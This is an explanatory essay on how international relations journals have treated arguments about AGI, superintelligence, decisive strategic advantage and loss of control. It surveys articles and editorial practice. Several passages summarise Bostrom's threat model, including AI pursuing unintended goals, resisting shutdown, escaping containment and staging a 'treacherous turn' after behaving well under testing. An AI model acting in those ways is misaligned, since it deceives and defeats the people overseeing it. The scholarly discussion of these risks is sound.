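# How International Relations Journals Have Received Arguments About AGI and Superintelligence

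## The arguments about advanced AI and the journals that judge them

International relations (IR) is the academic study of how states, international organisations and other actors deal with one another across borders, including why they fight, how they bargain and what keeps the peace. The field has long studied technology, especially nuclear weapons. Since 2014 a loose group of philosophers, computer scientists and policy researchers has argued that artificial intelligence should be among its most important topics. They think an AI system could come to match or exceed human abilities, and could then give one state lasting dominance over the others or escape human control. If either claim is true, it is among the most important facts about world politics. Yet for years the leading IR journals published almost nothing on these claims.

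### What the terms mean

A working definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that performs most cognitive tasks at or above human level, but there are many others. The oldest comes from a 1997 paper on international security, in which the physicist Mark Gubrud used the term for systems that could replace a human mind in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reprints the passage in a long list of rival definitions. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, came up with the same term independently in 2001.

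Later definitions mostly drop the military part. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Reporters found in 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had also agreed on a simpler test, at least $100 billion in profits. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead uses a well-educated adult as the standard and adapts psychological tests in ten areas, such as memory and reasoning. On that scale GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test.

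The IR scholar Jon Lindsay (2025) complained in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* that definitions of AGI are "all over the map". This matters for IR because a system could meet a profit-based definition without changing the military balance at all, while one that could run any phase of a military operation would change it a great deal. So a referee can't judge the claim that "AGI will transform the balance of power" without first knowing which kind of AGI the author means.

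Superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly all domains. AGI might lead to it quickly, slowly or not at all, and much of the argument depends on which of these happens. Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution, whether or not the system is general. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) connects this concept with forecasting models by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, and notes that it is defined by impact on the wider world rather than by a threshold of capability. Transformative AI is probably the easiest of the three concepts for an IR scholar to work with, since the field already judges railways and missiles by how they changed the power of states.

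### The claim about dominance

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, first stated both claims in full in *Superintelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2014). The book is more tentative than its reputation suggests. Bostrom thought machine superintelligence "somewhat likely" to arrive this century, did not claim that a breakthrough was close, and warned that many of the book's points were probably wrong. But Bostrom thought the default view, that people could reasonably ignore the prospect for now, was worse.

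A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. Bostrom puts it more starkly, as advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". The argument that AI could produce one needs three premises:

1. At some point AI capability rises very fast, because AI systems take over the work of improving AI.
2. One project enters this phase ahead of its rivals and stays ahead until it has a far stronger system than theirs.
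3. That project can turn its lead into economic and military power before anyone copies, steals or destroys what it has.

In Bostrom's simple model of the rapid rise, a system improves at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. The system's capability is *I*, and the effort of its human developers is a constant, *c*. If difficulty falls as capability grows, so that it equals 1/*I*, the developers' effort alone makes capability grow at the rate *cI*. This is exponential growth, and Bostrom sets the numbers so that capability doubles every 18 months. When the system also works on its own improvement, total effort becomes *c* + *I* and the growth rate becomes (*c* + *I*)*I*. Bostrom calls the point at which the system contributes as much as its developers the crossover. The next doubling after it takes only 7.5 months. Capability has risen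 a thousandfold by 17.9 months after the crossover, and at 18 months it becomes infinite in the equation.

Bostrom acknowledges that no real system would follow the model's curve that far, because physical limits would intervene, and that nobody knew how the difficulty of improving AI would change. He uses the model to show what the feedback could do. The curve is so steep largely because he assumes that improvement keeps getting easier. If each step got harder, the feedback would still operate, but the curve could be much flatter.

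How much a project's lead matters depends on how long the climb from human level to superintelligence takes. Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed, from the fission bomb to missiles with multiple warheads. The gaps between the leader and the next country were roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. If the climb takes days or weeks, gaps like these let the leader finish before anyone else starts. If it takes decades, they hardly matter. Between these extremes, an ordinary lead can become a very large one. Suppose the climb takes a year, with nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence, and one project starts six months before the next. The leader reaches superintelligence at month 12, three months before the follower reaches the crossover.

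Much therefore depends on how quickly AI capabilities change. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who later became prominent in AI safety, made this point in the comments under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book. He agreed that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive advantage, particularly if they surprised most of the world, but he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without such changes.

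IR scholars have most to say about how a lead in AI becomes power, and Bostrom has only a loose precedent for that step. The United States was the sole nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and, Bostrom suggests, may have had a decisive military advantage or been able to get one. Some prominent people, including Bertrand Russell, wanted it to threaten or launch a first strike to keep others from building the bomb, but it did not. The episode could be evidence that such advantages occur, or that states with them don't use them to dominate the world. *Superintelligence 8*, another post from the reading group, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted more generally that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

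Bostrom wrote mostly about "projects", and the winner in his book could be a government, a company or the AI itself. Later writers focused on states. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that superintelligence will bring "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the survival of the free world depends on beating China to it. This version of the argument is about great-power competition, one of the oldest subjects in International Relations.

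### The claim about control

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes. This argument has its own three premises:

1. Developers build AI systems capable enough to prevail against human opposition.
2. Some of those systems pursue goals that their developers did not intend.
3. People fail to correct the systems, because they notice too late or because the systems can resist.

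*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the argument as linked premises, presents two ideas from Bostrom's book that support the step about goals. The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals are largely independent, so a very capable system could have almost any goal, and its intelligence alone would not make it benevolent. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off, because these usually help a system achieve whatever its final goal is. On this argument, a system could come into conflict with people without hating them, because they control resources it can use or might stop it.

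Bostrom argues separately that people might be unable to correct a superintelligence with the wrong goals. Developers could limit what a system can do, for instance by cutting it off from the outside world, or they could shape its goals. Bostrom regards the limits as unreliable because a superintelligence might find ways around them that no human had thought of. Developers would also struggle to test whether they had given it the right goals, because a system with the wrong ones would have reason to behave well while it was weak and people could still change it. Good behaviour in early trials would therefore prove little. Bostrom calls the moment when such a system stops cooperating the "treacherous turn", and concludes that humanity would probably get only one chance to set the goals correctly.

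The claim that AI could give one actor a decisive strategic advantage is separate from the claim that humans could lose control of AI, though writers on AI often conflate them. A state could win such an advantage with AI systems that obey it perfectly, and an AI system could destroy a civilisation and itself, leaving no one dominant. The two claims coincide in Bostrom's worst case, where the AI itself holds the advantage. Dominance by one state is a familiar topic for IR journals, even if the cause is new, whereas loss of control introduces a new kind of actor that most theories of world politics have no place for. IR theorists have objections to both claims.

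### The journals

A refereed journal sends manuscripts to outside scholars for anonymous review before accepting them, and its editors and referees decide what it publishes. Krista Wiegand (2020), in *Can IR have its own big 3 journals*, counted 95 IR journals in one standard index, though a few, including an oceanography journal, hardly count as IR. Six matter most here. The table gives the rankings that Wiegand, then co-editor of *International Studies Quarterly*, reported for them. The reputation ranks come from a survey by the Teaching, Research and International Policy project (TRIP) at William and Mary, which codes IR journal articles and surveys IR scholars every few years. The citation ranks come from the same index as Wiegand's count.

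| Journal | Reputation among IR scholars | Citation rank among IR journals | Main territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International Organization* | 1 | 2 | Cooperation, institutions, political economy |
| *International Studies Quarterly* | 2 | 22 | The whole field |
| *International Security* | 3 | 1 | War, strategy, nuclear weapons |
| *World Politics* | 6 | 15 | IR and, increasingly, comparative politics |
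| *European Journal of International Relations* | 9 | 6 | Theory, with a strong European readership |
| *Security Studies* | 11 | below 19 | Theory and history of war and strategy |

The two rankings differ most on *International Studies Quarterly*, and Wiegand argues that citation counts are a poor guide to reputation. *Disciplinary Divides and Convergences* (Aydın and Dizdaroğlu 2026) compared IR scholars in Turkey and the United States using TRIP's 2022–23 survey, and found that the four journals US scholars considered most influential had not changed since 2017. *International Organization* received 17.5% of the choices, *International Studies Quarterly* 12.3%, *International Security* 11.4% and *Foreign Affairs* 7.2%.

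*Foreign Affairs* is a policy magazine. Its editors choose and often commission the essays, which are short, written for officials and general readers, and not sent to anonymous referees. Think tanks such as RAND publish reports by their own staff or invited experts, usually with some review that they arrange themselves. Interdisciplinary journals use anonymous referees, but these may be philosophers, computer scientists or futures researchers, who may not ask what an IR scholar would. In *The International Relations Discipline, 1980-2006*, Maliniak, Oakes and colleagues (2007) built TRIP's database of the field's 12 leading journals. They included all six journals in the table but left out *Foreign Affairs* and *Foreign Policy*, despite their high rankings, because neither is peer-reviewed.

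Maliniak and colleagues justified their focus on articles partly by arguing that peer review does more than other forms of publication to define a field. Books are also important, but their main ideas usually appear in articles as well. Careers depend on the same journals. Wiegand writes that scholars seeking tenure in political science departments often have to explain to colleagues which IR journals are good, and some departments require an article in a top general political science journal. Graduate courses draw heavily on the leading journals, so the articles they publish influence what future scholars and referees consider settled. An argument that appears only in magazines and reports can influence a government and still not count as a finding in IR.

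### The puzzle

The journals did cover AI. In *AI IR*, Baele, Bukhari and colleagues (2024) described the literature on AI and international relations as "thriving yet still fragmented". Ingvild Bode, in a review article published in Arabic, found that this literature went back further than one might expect and centred on the balance of power, disinformation, governance and ethics. Work on the balance of power could in principle include a decisive strategic advantage, but neither superintelligence nor loss of control is among Bode's main themes or the three newer ones the review identifies.

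The claims were also relevant to the field's concerns. The possible benefits listed in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), such as less conflict over scarce goods and better monitoring of arms control agreements, are IR topics, as are the dangers. The claims might matter even if they are false. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) observes that uncertainty about superintelligence could raise tensions between states whether or not it is close. A government that believes in a decisive advantage may also act on that belief. IR scholars have been willing to write about these subjects when asked. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Mitre, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), a report rather than a journal publication, collected papers that RAND and a University of Pennsylvania institute had commissioned. One contributor was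 James Fearon, whose work on the causes of war is standard reading in the discipline.

There are several possible explanations. Editors may have rejected papers about AGI as a poor fit. Referees may have wanted historical cases, which a technology without a history can't provide, or distrusted any argument that rests on a forecast. The claims may look implausible under the field's theories, and those theories may be right. The subject may also have carried a stigma. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) says that academic researchers until recently treated open discussion of AGI as speculative or even taboo, and Bostrom warned in 2014 that an association with hype might lead respected scientists to avoid the topic. Or perhaps few people submitted such papers, since many of those who made the arguments worked outside political science and had little to gain from publishing in its journals.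 The journals' guidelines and tables of contents are public, but referee reports are confidential, so the reasons for any particular rejection mostly have to be inferred.

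## What refereed IR journals have published on advanced AI, 2014 to 2026

IR scholars wrote a good deal about AI between 2014 and 2026. Most of the best-known articles are about war, most appeared after 2017, and several state early on which kinds of AI they cover. Such a limit, which social scientists call a scope condition, is normally good practice because nobody can test an argument about everything. But when many authors choose the same limit, the topics outside it go unstudied, and in this case those were mostly about AGI.

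### Horowitz's limit to narrow AI

Later writers on AI and military power often cite Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), which appeared in the first volume of the *Texas National Security Review*. Horowitz placed AI systems on a continuum from narrow systems to "super-intelligent" general AI. His example of a narrow system was AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go but could do nothing else. For the other end, he cited Bostrom on a system that might take over the world and eliminate humans as an accidental result of its programming. He placed "transformative AI" between the two, nearer the general end, and defined it as a system that can go beyond one narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. Most writers instead define transformative AI by its effects on society.

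He then limited the article to how "narrow applications" of AI might affect the balance of power, because he expected narrow systems to matter most to militaries over the next two decades and because experts disagreed about when an AI that could outpace humans would arrive. Some expected it in the short to medium term, while others thought it was still hundreds of years away. As evidence, he cited surveys that asked AI researchers when AI would be able to write a best-selling book. Half expected it by 2049, and about three quarters thought it could take until 2090.

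Horowitz set AGI aside because experts disagreed about when it would arrive, not because he thought it impossible or unimportant. That is a good reason for one scholar to start with a more tractable subject, but a much weaker one for a whole field to leave AGI unstudied, because the experts have not ruled out that AGI is near.

Horowitz's "adoption capacity" theory would also have been hard to apply to AGI, because there were no organisations, budgets or doctrines for him to study. The theory holds that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much money and reorganisation it requires. The Royal Navy, for example, invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but used the planes as spotters for its battleships. The Japanese and American navies overtook it by using carriers as floating airfields. Even for narrow AI, Horowitz thought he had to adapt the theory, because no armed force had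 yet used AI in a way that counted as a military innovation.

Horowitz asked whether the leader in AI can keep its lead, and the argument for a decisive strategic advantage depends on the answer. If commercial companies drive progress, he reasoned, the technology will spread quickly and the first country to adopt it will gain little lasting advantage. If the important military uses come out of secret defence research, or if computing becomes so expensive that only the richest countries and firms can afford it, the leaders will stay ahead. This is close to the third premise of Bostrom's argument, that a project can turn its lead into power before anyone copies it, but Horowitz left out the very fast rise in capability that makes the premise alarming.

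Horowitz's limit to narrow AI became outdated sooner than he expected. Toni Erskine and Steven Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, record that in late 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each made agreements with partners to supply their AI models for American defence and national security work. These general-purpose language models belong somewhere in the middle of the 2018 continuum, since they can write, translate, program and summarise intelligence reports. The agreements mean that armed forces were adopting something outside the article's scope about six years into its two decades, though they don't prove that such models have changed the balance of power.

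### Payne's few paragraphs on AGI

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 article in the strategy journal *Survival*, Kenneth Payne set no such limit. Payne compared AI with nuclear weapons and concluded that AI might be more revolutionary. Nuclear strategy remained a contest between human minds, subject to fear, pride and misjudgement, but AI could hand part of that contest to something that does not think as people do. Most of the article concerns systems that existed or soon would, but several passages discuss AGI, and together they include versions of both the claim about dominance and the claim about control.

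Payne argued that a small advantage in the quality of AI might be decisive in war, because the better algorithm could comprehensively beat the rest. By contrast, even a crude nuclear arsenal like North Korea's can deter a stronger country. He thought a small lead in AI might also accelerate, "perhaps even towards 'superintelligent' AGI". In the most dangerous scenario, one power threatens to dominate and its rivals take great risks to prevent it. A nuclear deterrent would help them only if the leader's AI had not found a way to stop them retaliating. Payne added that military power could pass from several states to one with unprecedented speed.

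This amounts to a short argument for decisive strategic advantage, including an answer to the obvious objection about nuclear weapons. Payne did not press the argument. He thought another danger was perhaps more likely, that states unable to tell whose AI is best would gamble and miscalculate.

Payne treated control as a principal–agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts on your behalf to do what you want. An AI system might do something unexpected because people had specified their intentions badly, or because it had developed subordinate motives of its own while carrying them out. The second possibility is much the same as Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. But Payne saw no credible, imminent prospect of a malign machine, and called an AGI with incompatible goals a "spectre, albeit distant". In his closing pages he set the warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk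 against the doubts of two leading AI researchers, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, who thought progress towards AGI had been faltering. Hinton has since become one of the best-known people warning about loss of control.

Payne's article is the clearest evidence that an author could raise both claims in a strategy journal as early as 2018. They probably caused no trouble because they take up only a few hedged paragraphs of a 26-page article, and his thesis about human psychology doesn't depend on them.

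### A definition with no room for AGI

*Prediction and Judgment* (2022), by Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, appeared in *International Security*, the most cited journal in the field. They applied an economic argument to war. Machine learning makes statistical prediction cheaper, and when something becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable. For prediction, those are good data and clear judgment. Both tend to be scarce in war, so Goldfarb and Lindsay expected armies that rely on AI to face uncertainty, organisational friction and constant controversy, and to need their people more than before.

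An earlier version of the argument, Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* (2020), mentions AGI in passing, then treats recent advances in machine learning as better, faster and cheaper prediction. It uses "prediction" in the broad statistical sense of "the process of filling in missing information", which covers translation, image recognition and playing Go as well as forecasting. On this view, nearly all of AI's impressive achievements up to that time were achievements in prediction.

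Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument excludes AGI more thoroughly than Horowitz's did, and in a way readers could easily miss. Horowitz told readers he was leaving AGI out, so they could consider how including it would change his argument. If AI supplies prediction and people supply judgment, as Goldfarb and Lindsay argue, better AI will always make people more important. But most people define AGI as able to perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as a human, and weighing one aim against another seems to be a cognitive task. A machine that could do it would replace people in at least some of the work the argument reserves for them. Goldfarb and Lindsay could answer that judgment includes deciding what a country wants, which no machine can settle on its behalf. That may be true, but it concerns who has the right to decide, and a government could still give the decision to a machine. Their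 conclusion seems sound for systems that only predict, but it isn't evidence about AGI in either direction.

Lindsay was more openly sceptical in a later article for the *Texas National Security Review*. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) observed that the AI revolution had seemed imminent for nearly a century without arriving, though Lindsay allowed that this time might be different. He argued that commercial AI succeeds because it operates within institutions that suit it, and that war may not provide them. In the same journal's *Policy Roundtable* on AI and international security, Paul Scharre and Horowitz wrote that AI systems at the time "lack the general-purpose reasoning that humans use". Other contributors noted that programs which excel at games often fail outside the game's controlled setting, which was a fair description of AlphaGo. Lindsay's 2025 essay on AGI itself appeared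 on a university institute's website rather than in a journal.

### Human extinction as a subject for IR

Two scholars published on extinction in refereed IR journals, which suggests that the size of a claim did not by itself rule out publication. When Audra Mitchell wrote *Is IR going extinct?* (*European Journal of International Relations*, 2016), influential writers on "existential risk" were arguing that humanity could die out, and conservation biologists had decades of evidence that the Earth might be entering its sixth mass extinction. Survival is central to most schools of IR, but the discipline had no framework for thinking about the end of a species. Mitchell traced earlier thinking about catastrophe through ideas such as nuclear winter and "omnicide", and argued that IR scholars had wrongly treated extinction as just a very large amount of death.

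Mitchell does not mention AI in the abstract, which is mainly about the loss of living species. The article's publication is therefore weak evidence of how a paper on superintelligence would have fared. Mitchell could point to extinctions that biologists had already counted. The argument is also a philosophical one about how IR scholars should understand extinction, and it doesn't depend on predicting whether or when humans will go extinct.

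Nathan Sears came closer to the claims about AI. *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats* (Sears 2021), in the *Journal of Global Security Studies*, argues that humanity's growing capacity to destroy itself amounts to a material "revolution" in international politics. It draws on historical security materialism, which uses people's physical conditions, including the means of destruction, to explain how they protect themselves. On this view, old assumptions about security and survival fail once those means can end civilisation. *Nathan Sears*, a tribute to this work, describes the resulting move from the security of individual states to "existential security" for humanity. It lists AGI among the threats that concerned Sears, along with nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and climate change.

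An author who puts AGI on a list like this can still persuade readers who doubt that AGI will arrive, because nuclear weapons alone are enough to support the main thesis. But this also means that the argument for including AGI gets little scrutiny. Later work on existential security has not necessarily examined that argument more closely. Rhys Lewis-Jones's *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (2025), published in the *Journal of International Political Theory*, applied the framework to nuclear weapons.

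### After ChatGPT

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, IR scholars were writing about AI systems that many of their readers had used. Baele and Bukhari cited a survey of 480 AI researchers in *Charting AI IR*, the opening essay of a 2024 forum in *International Studies Review*. Of those researchers, 73% agreed that AI was likely to bring social change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and more than a third found it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

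Stéphane Baele and Iqraa Bukhari then sorted the IR literature into work on war, on international laws and norms, and on strategy. They discussed the question of revolution at some length but did not return to the catastrophe figure. They came closest to discussing decisive strategic advantage when they described a dispute about first movers. Some authors feared that a state with much better AI analysis would gain a decisive advantage in making decisions and become more aggressive, while Horowitz and others expected AI to spread too quickly for any state to gain such an advantage. On the whole, Baele and Bukhari thought AI was deepening existing gaps and rivalries but had not yet upset the international system.

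In the same forum, Christopher Whyte, Scott Cuomo and Benjamin Jensen complained that too much IR work on AI came down to a story of bigger, faster, smarter and better machines. They urged colleagues to study the institutions that adopt AI, arguing that these would shape its political effects more than the technology would. They also conceded that many scholars reason from the characteristics of narrow AI, and that it is unclear how far their assumptions apply to more autonomous systems. They raised this as one uncertainty among several, but it is a real problem for much of the work from 2018 to 2022.

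Payne's contribution is the most interesting because he changed his mind in it. He had argued in earlier work that AI would be good at tactics but poor at strategy. Tactics often comes down to movement, aim and supply, while strategy requires a "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people think and intend. Payne wrote that he would have ended the paper there a year earlier, but large language models had since improved so much that he thought some sort of artificial theory of mind might soon be possible. Although he had reasoned carefully about the limits of AI, one of the main ones looked doubtful within about a year. Other authors who based a conclusion on something AI could not do ran the same risk.

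The *RUSI Journal*, which belongs to a London defence think tank, ran a special section in 2024. In *Analytical Frameworks and the Geopolitics of AI*, Payne, Watts and colleagues (2024) asked whether AI was so transformative that scholars needed to rethink international relations, or whether the hype would fade. The section consisted of five expert comments and a literature review (Emma De Angelis, *An Introduction*). Tom Watts titled his comment "Why International Relations Scholars Should Approach AI with Caution".

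The literature review was Bode's *AI Technologies and International Relations*, the original of the article that later appeared in Arabic. It sorts the literature into themes and helps explain why AGI had no obvious place in it. Bode found that strategic studies scholars mostly applied existing concepts to AI, such as the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself can make others less safe. Some of these scholars treated technology as a neutral tool that states use for their own ends. Others thought it followed its own logic and that states could only adapt. A further group, mostly specialists in military innovation, doubted that AI was revolutionary. Few saw an urgent need for new concepts.

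An argument about dominance can fit this pattern because it concerns a state using a very powerful tool, but an argument about loss of control fits badly. Scholars who regard AI as a neutral tool don't account for an AI that acts against its owner, and those who think technology follows its own logic are usually thinking of the long-term development of machines in general rather than one system with goals.

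Joe Burton, another of the five experts, did address superintelligence directly. In *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines*, he thought realist, liberal and critical theories could already explain a lot about AI. He drew on his own work on securitization, the presentation of an issue as an existential threat to justify exceptional measures. In his view, talk of AI as an existential threat, "General AI and Superintelligence in particular", serves political and commercial purposes, including raising money for new military AI projects.

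Burton may well be right about who benefits, but people can profit from a warning that is true, as arms manufacturers did from accurate reports of German rearmament in the 1930s. Research on how the warning is used doesn't settle whether AGI is coming or what it would do. It is a convenient way for IR scholars to write about superintelligence, because the evidence consists of speeches, budgets and strategy papers that already exist. Burton himself told colleagues to spend as much time on computer science journals as on IR ones, and warned that IR would stagnate if they did not.

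In *War and peace in the age of AI*, Valerie Sticher argued that the debate over whether AI is a revolution or hype distracts people from a subtler but profound change already under way. Sticher also acknowledged that AI was moving from narrow applications to more capable general-purpose models. The argument has some merit, but the two sides disagree about the future course of those same models, and focusing on changes already under way does not settle that disagreement.

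### Machines as actors

If AI systems could escape human control, IR scholars would have to treat them as actors in their own right. Erskine has gone further towards this than most. In *AI and the future of IR*, written for the fiftieth-anniversary issue of the *Review of International Studies*, Erskine asked whether an intelligent machine could be a moral agent, meaning something that can bear duties and be blamed for failing in them. IR scholars already treat individual people as moral agents, and many do the same for formal organisations such as states. Erskine worked out what qualifies people and organisations as moral agents, and then what a machine would need to qualify.

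Erskine concluded that machines currently lack the necessary "reflexive autonomy". She used examples from war to argue that confusing the different kinds of agent makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. Because she set out her criteria before applying them, a future system could in principle meet them, and the framework would still be usable. It is one of the few pieces of IR theory on AI that improvements in AI would not automatically make obsolete.

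Moral agency and loss of control are different problems, however. A system doesn't need to understand duties to resist being switched off. A goal and enough capability could be enough, and a machine that fails Erskine's test completely might be more dangerous for that reason. Her article is about whom to blame when a machine does harm, and it wasn't meant to settle whether people could stop the machine.

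In their 2026 introduction to a special issue on AI and the decision to go to war, Erskine and Miller wrote that they were concerned with existing technologies, and that their title did not come from "futuristic forebodings" about AI surpassing people and escaping their control. They called claims that developers had achieved AGI, or were about to, unfounded. Language models, they argued, predict which symbol is likely to come next, and neither understand nor deliberate, however much they seem to. They saw a danger that leaders would mistake this imitation for real deliberation and hand over decisions about war.

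That danger is real, and 13 other articles in the special issue examine it from different angles. Erskine and Miller's dismissal of AGI is less satisfying. Whether a language model truly understands anything concerns its inner nature, but most definitions of AGI concern what a system can do, and a machine that only imitates a strategist could still win. Erskine and Miller also dismissed AGI in a few sentences, whereas an author who thought it was near would have had to spend most of an article defending the idea. To be fair, they were stating the scope of a special issue, and its conclusions about present-day systems could stand even if they were wrong about AGI. Miller is a longtime editor of *International Security*, so the view is not marginal in the field.

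Scholars have also written about machines as actors in nuclear crises. James Johnson's *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* (*European Journal of International Security*, 2026) described generative AI as a "synthetic cognitive and strategic actor" that influences how leaders imagine what an enemy will do next. A model asked to simulate a crisis might make an unlikely path to war seem normal, or attribute hostile intentions to the enemy with unjustified confidence. Leaders who acted on the simulation could bring about the escalation it described.

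Johnson's subject is speculative, since no nuclear crisis has yet gone this way. He thanked the journal's anonymous reviewers, so referees were willing to pass an article about a future danger from AI. His funding came from Longview Philanthropy, which funds work on catastrophic risks. But the machine he describes does its damage through advice, which leaders could ignore if they distrusted it. IR scholars have also studied superpower crises, the setting he uses, for more than 60 years.

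### *International Security* in 2026

The winter 2025/26 issue of *International Security* had two articles on AI among its five titles, a large share for a quarterly that covers all of war and strategy. One explains, in the words of its title, "Why Artificial Intelligence Empowers Cyber Defense over Offense". The other, Joel Brenner's "Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise" (2026), concludes that AI could not put an end to surprise attacks.

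Brenner had several reasons, and they don't all depend on how capable AI is. Often spies can't collect the data needed to foresee an attack, or the law forbids using them. Someone may also have corrupted the data, or an enemy's AI may have planted false ones. A superintelligence would face some of these obstacles too, since it couldn't recover a secret that left no trace. Politicians who ignore or distort what their intelligence services tell them would also remain a problem. Brenner also claimed that AI "cannot be relied on for judgment". That claim does depend on what AI systems can do, and could become false as they improve. The article appeared in the same journal as Goldfarb and Lindsay's, four years later, and both leave judgment to people.

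Neither AI nor AGI appears in any title in the spring or summer 2026 issues of *International Security*. The spring issue included articles on nuclear first use, Cold War analogies and a possible Chinese missile blockade of Taiwan, and the summer issue included a retrospective on the journal's first fifty years. Horowitz returned to AI in 2026 with an article on strategic stability for a special issue. *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), a *Texas National Security Review* podcast episode, introduced that issue.

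### Where AGI appeared, and what titles can't show

Of the articles described here, only Mitchell's and the three in *International Security* appeared in the six leading journals. The others appeared in newer, more specialised or more policy-oriented ones. None makes AGI its main subject. AGI appears as a topic the author declines to discuss, as the worst case in an argument about a nearer-term issue, as one threat on a longer list, or as a kind of rhetoric. An article that treats AGI in any of these ways can still be publishable if its author is wrong about when, or whether, AGI will arrive. That is not true of an article arguing that AGI could let one state dominate the others, or that people could lose control of it.

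Titles are an imperfect guide to this literature. A title search for "AGI" would miss Payne's 2018 article, although it discusses both AGI and dominance, and Sears's title mentions only existential threats. An article in the summer 2026 issue of *International Security* asks whether new technology will make submarines easier to find. Its title doesn't mention AI, but the article bears on whether the leader in AI could ever disarm a nuclear rival, because several nuclear powers rely on submarines to ensure they can retaliate.

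Searching full texts instead returns false matches. In the 2024 forum, Payne called AI "superintelligent in some dimensions", meaning that computers calculate faster and remember more accurately than people do. A search would count that as a discussion of superintelligence. Contents lists can also omit recent articles, since an article like Johnson's can be online for months before it appears in an issue.

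The reviews by Bode and by Baele and Bukhari are a useful check because they grouped articles by argument. Neither identified work on AGI as a strand of the field. But both came out in 2024, so they don't cover later articles. They were also limited to published work, so they can't show whether editors rejected papers on AGI or never received any.

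## How editors screen manuscripts, and how a paper on AGI fares

The journals publish their procedures and criteria, and several editors have described how they screen manuscripts. These sources make it possible to follow a hypothetical paper on AGI through the process and see where it would run into trouble.

### From submission to print

*International Security*'s *Submission Guidelines* describe the process at the field's most cited journal. One or more editors read each manuscript. If it seems suitable, they send it to two or three outside scholars for anonymous review, in which neither author nor referees learn each other's names. Manuscripts with good reports then go to all the editors, who choose the articles for the next issue. They hold few accepted articles over for later issues, so a paper competes with the others that got good reports that quarter. A decision usually takes three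 to four months, and editing and publication take another five or six.

Sean Lynn-Jones recalls in *Scholarly Research & Policy Relevance* that he had primary responsibility for reading and evaluating every manuscript from 1987 to 1991 and again from 1998 to 2018. He therefore had a great deal of influence over which papers reached referees in the first few years after Bostrom's book. In 2012, nearly 300 authors a year were already competing for about 20 places, according to the Belfer Center's *Paul Doty's Legacy Lives on Through Influential Journal*.

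The odds are similar at *Security Studies*, which receives around 300 manuscripts a year and publishes 20 to 25 articles, an acceptance rate of about 7.5%, according to its *Guidelines for Contributors*. The editors reject "a significant proportion" without outside review (desk rejection) because a paper is a poor fit, underdeveloped or clearly not good enough. According to the publisher's figures in *About this journal*, the median wait for a first decision was nine days across all manuscripts, but 75 days for those that went to referees. At least half of the manuscripts therefore received a decision within nine days, and nearly all of those decisions must have been desk rejections.

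*International Studies Quarterly* has been more open about its records. Nedal and Nexon (2018), in *Gender in the International Studies Quarterly Review Process*, analysed 2,786 manuscripts that the journal received between 2013 and 2017. Before a change of procedure in 2016, editors desk-rejected 44% of the papers written only by men and 36% of those with at least one female author. Of the papers that reached referees, editors rejected 75% at the first decision, invited 22% to revise and resubmit, and accepted 2%. They later rejected roughly 23% of the revised papers. These figures imply that about one submission in nine was accepted.

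According to these records, a single editor could veto a desk rejection, which matters for an unusual paper, though often very few editors took part in the decision. Papers with formal mathematical models were less likely to be desk rejected, other things being equal, but did no better once they reached referees. A paper that modeled the argument about AGI as a game between two states might have got past the editors more easily than one that made the same argument in prose.

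### An imaginary paper on dominance

Suppose a scholar writes a 12,000-word paper arguing that the first state to own AGI would dominate all the others. The paper follows Bostrom's three premises and adds a theory of how a lead in AI becomes military power.

The subject of the paper on dominance should be acceptable to *International Security*, which publishes articles on policy, theory, history and technology. The last category covers the "scientific and technological dimensions of international security". In a 1991 guide for contributors, Teresa Johnson wrote that the journal's editors rejected very few papers solely for being outside its scope. More papers failed what she called the "so what?" test, because readers would learn nothing important from them even if everything in them were true. The paper on dominance easily passes that test.

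A paper on loss of control would have more trouble with scope. *International Security* defines security by the causes, conduct and consequences of wars, and *Security Studies* only accepts work that emphasises war or the conditions of peace. An AI system that escapes its developers' control might cause enormous harm without any state attacking another. The author could fit the journals' scope by writing about an AI system that starts a war against its government's wishes, but that would leave out other, perhaps more important, versions of the argument.

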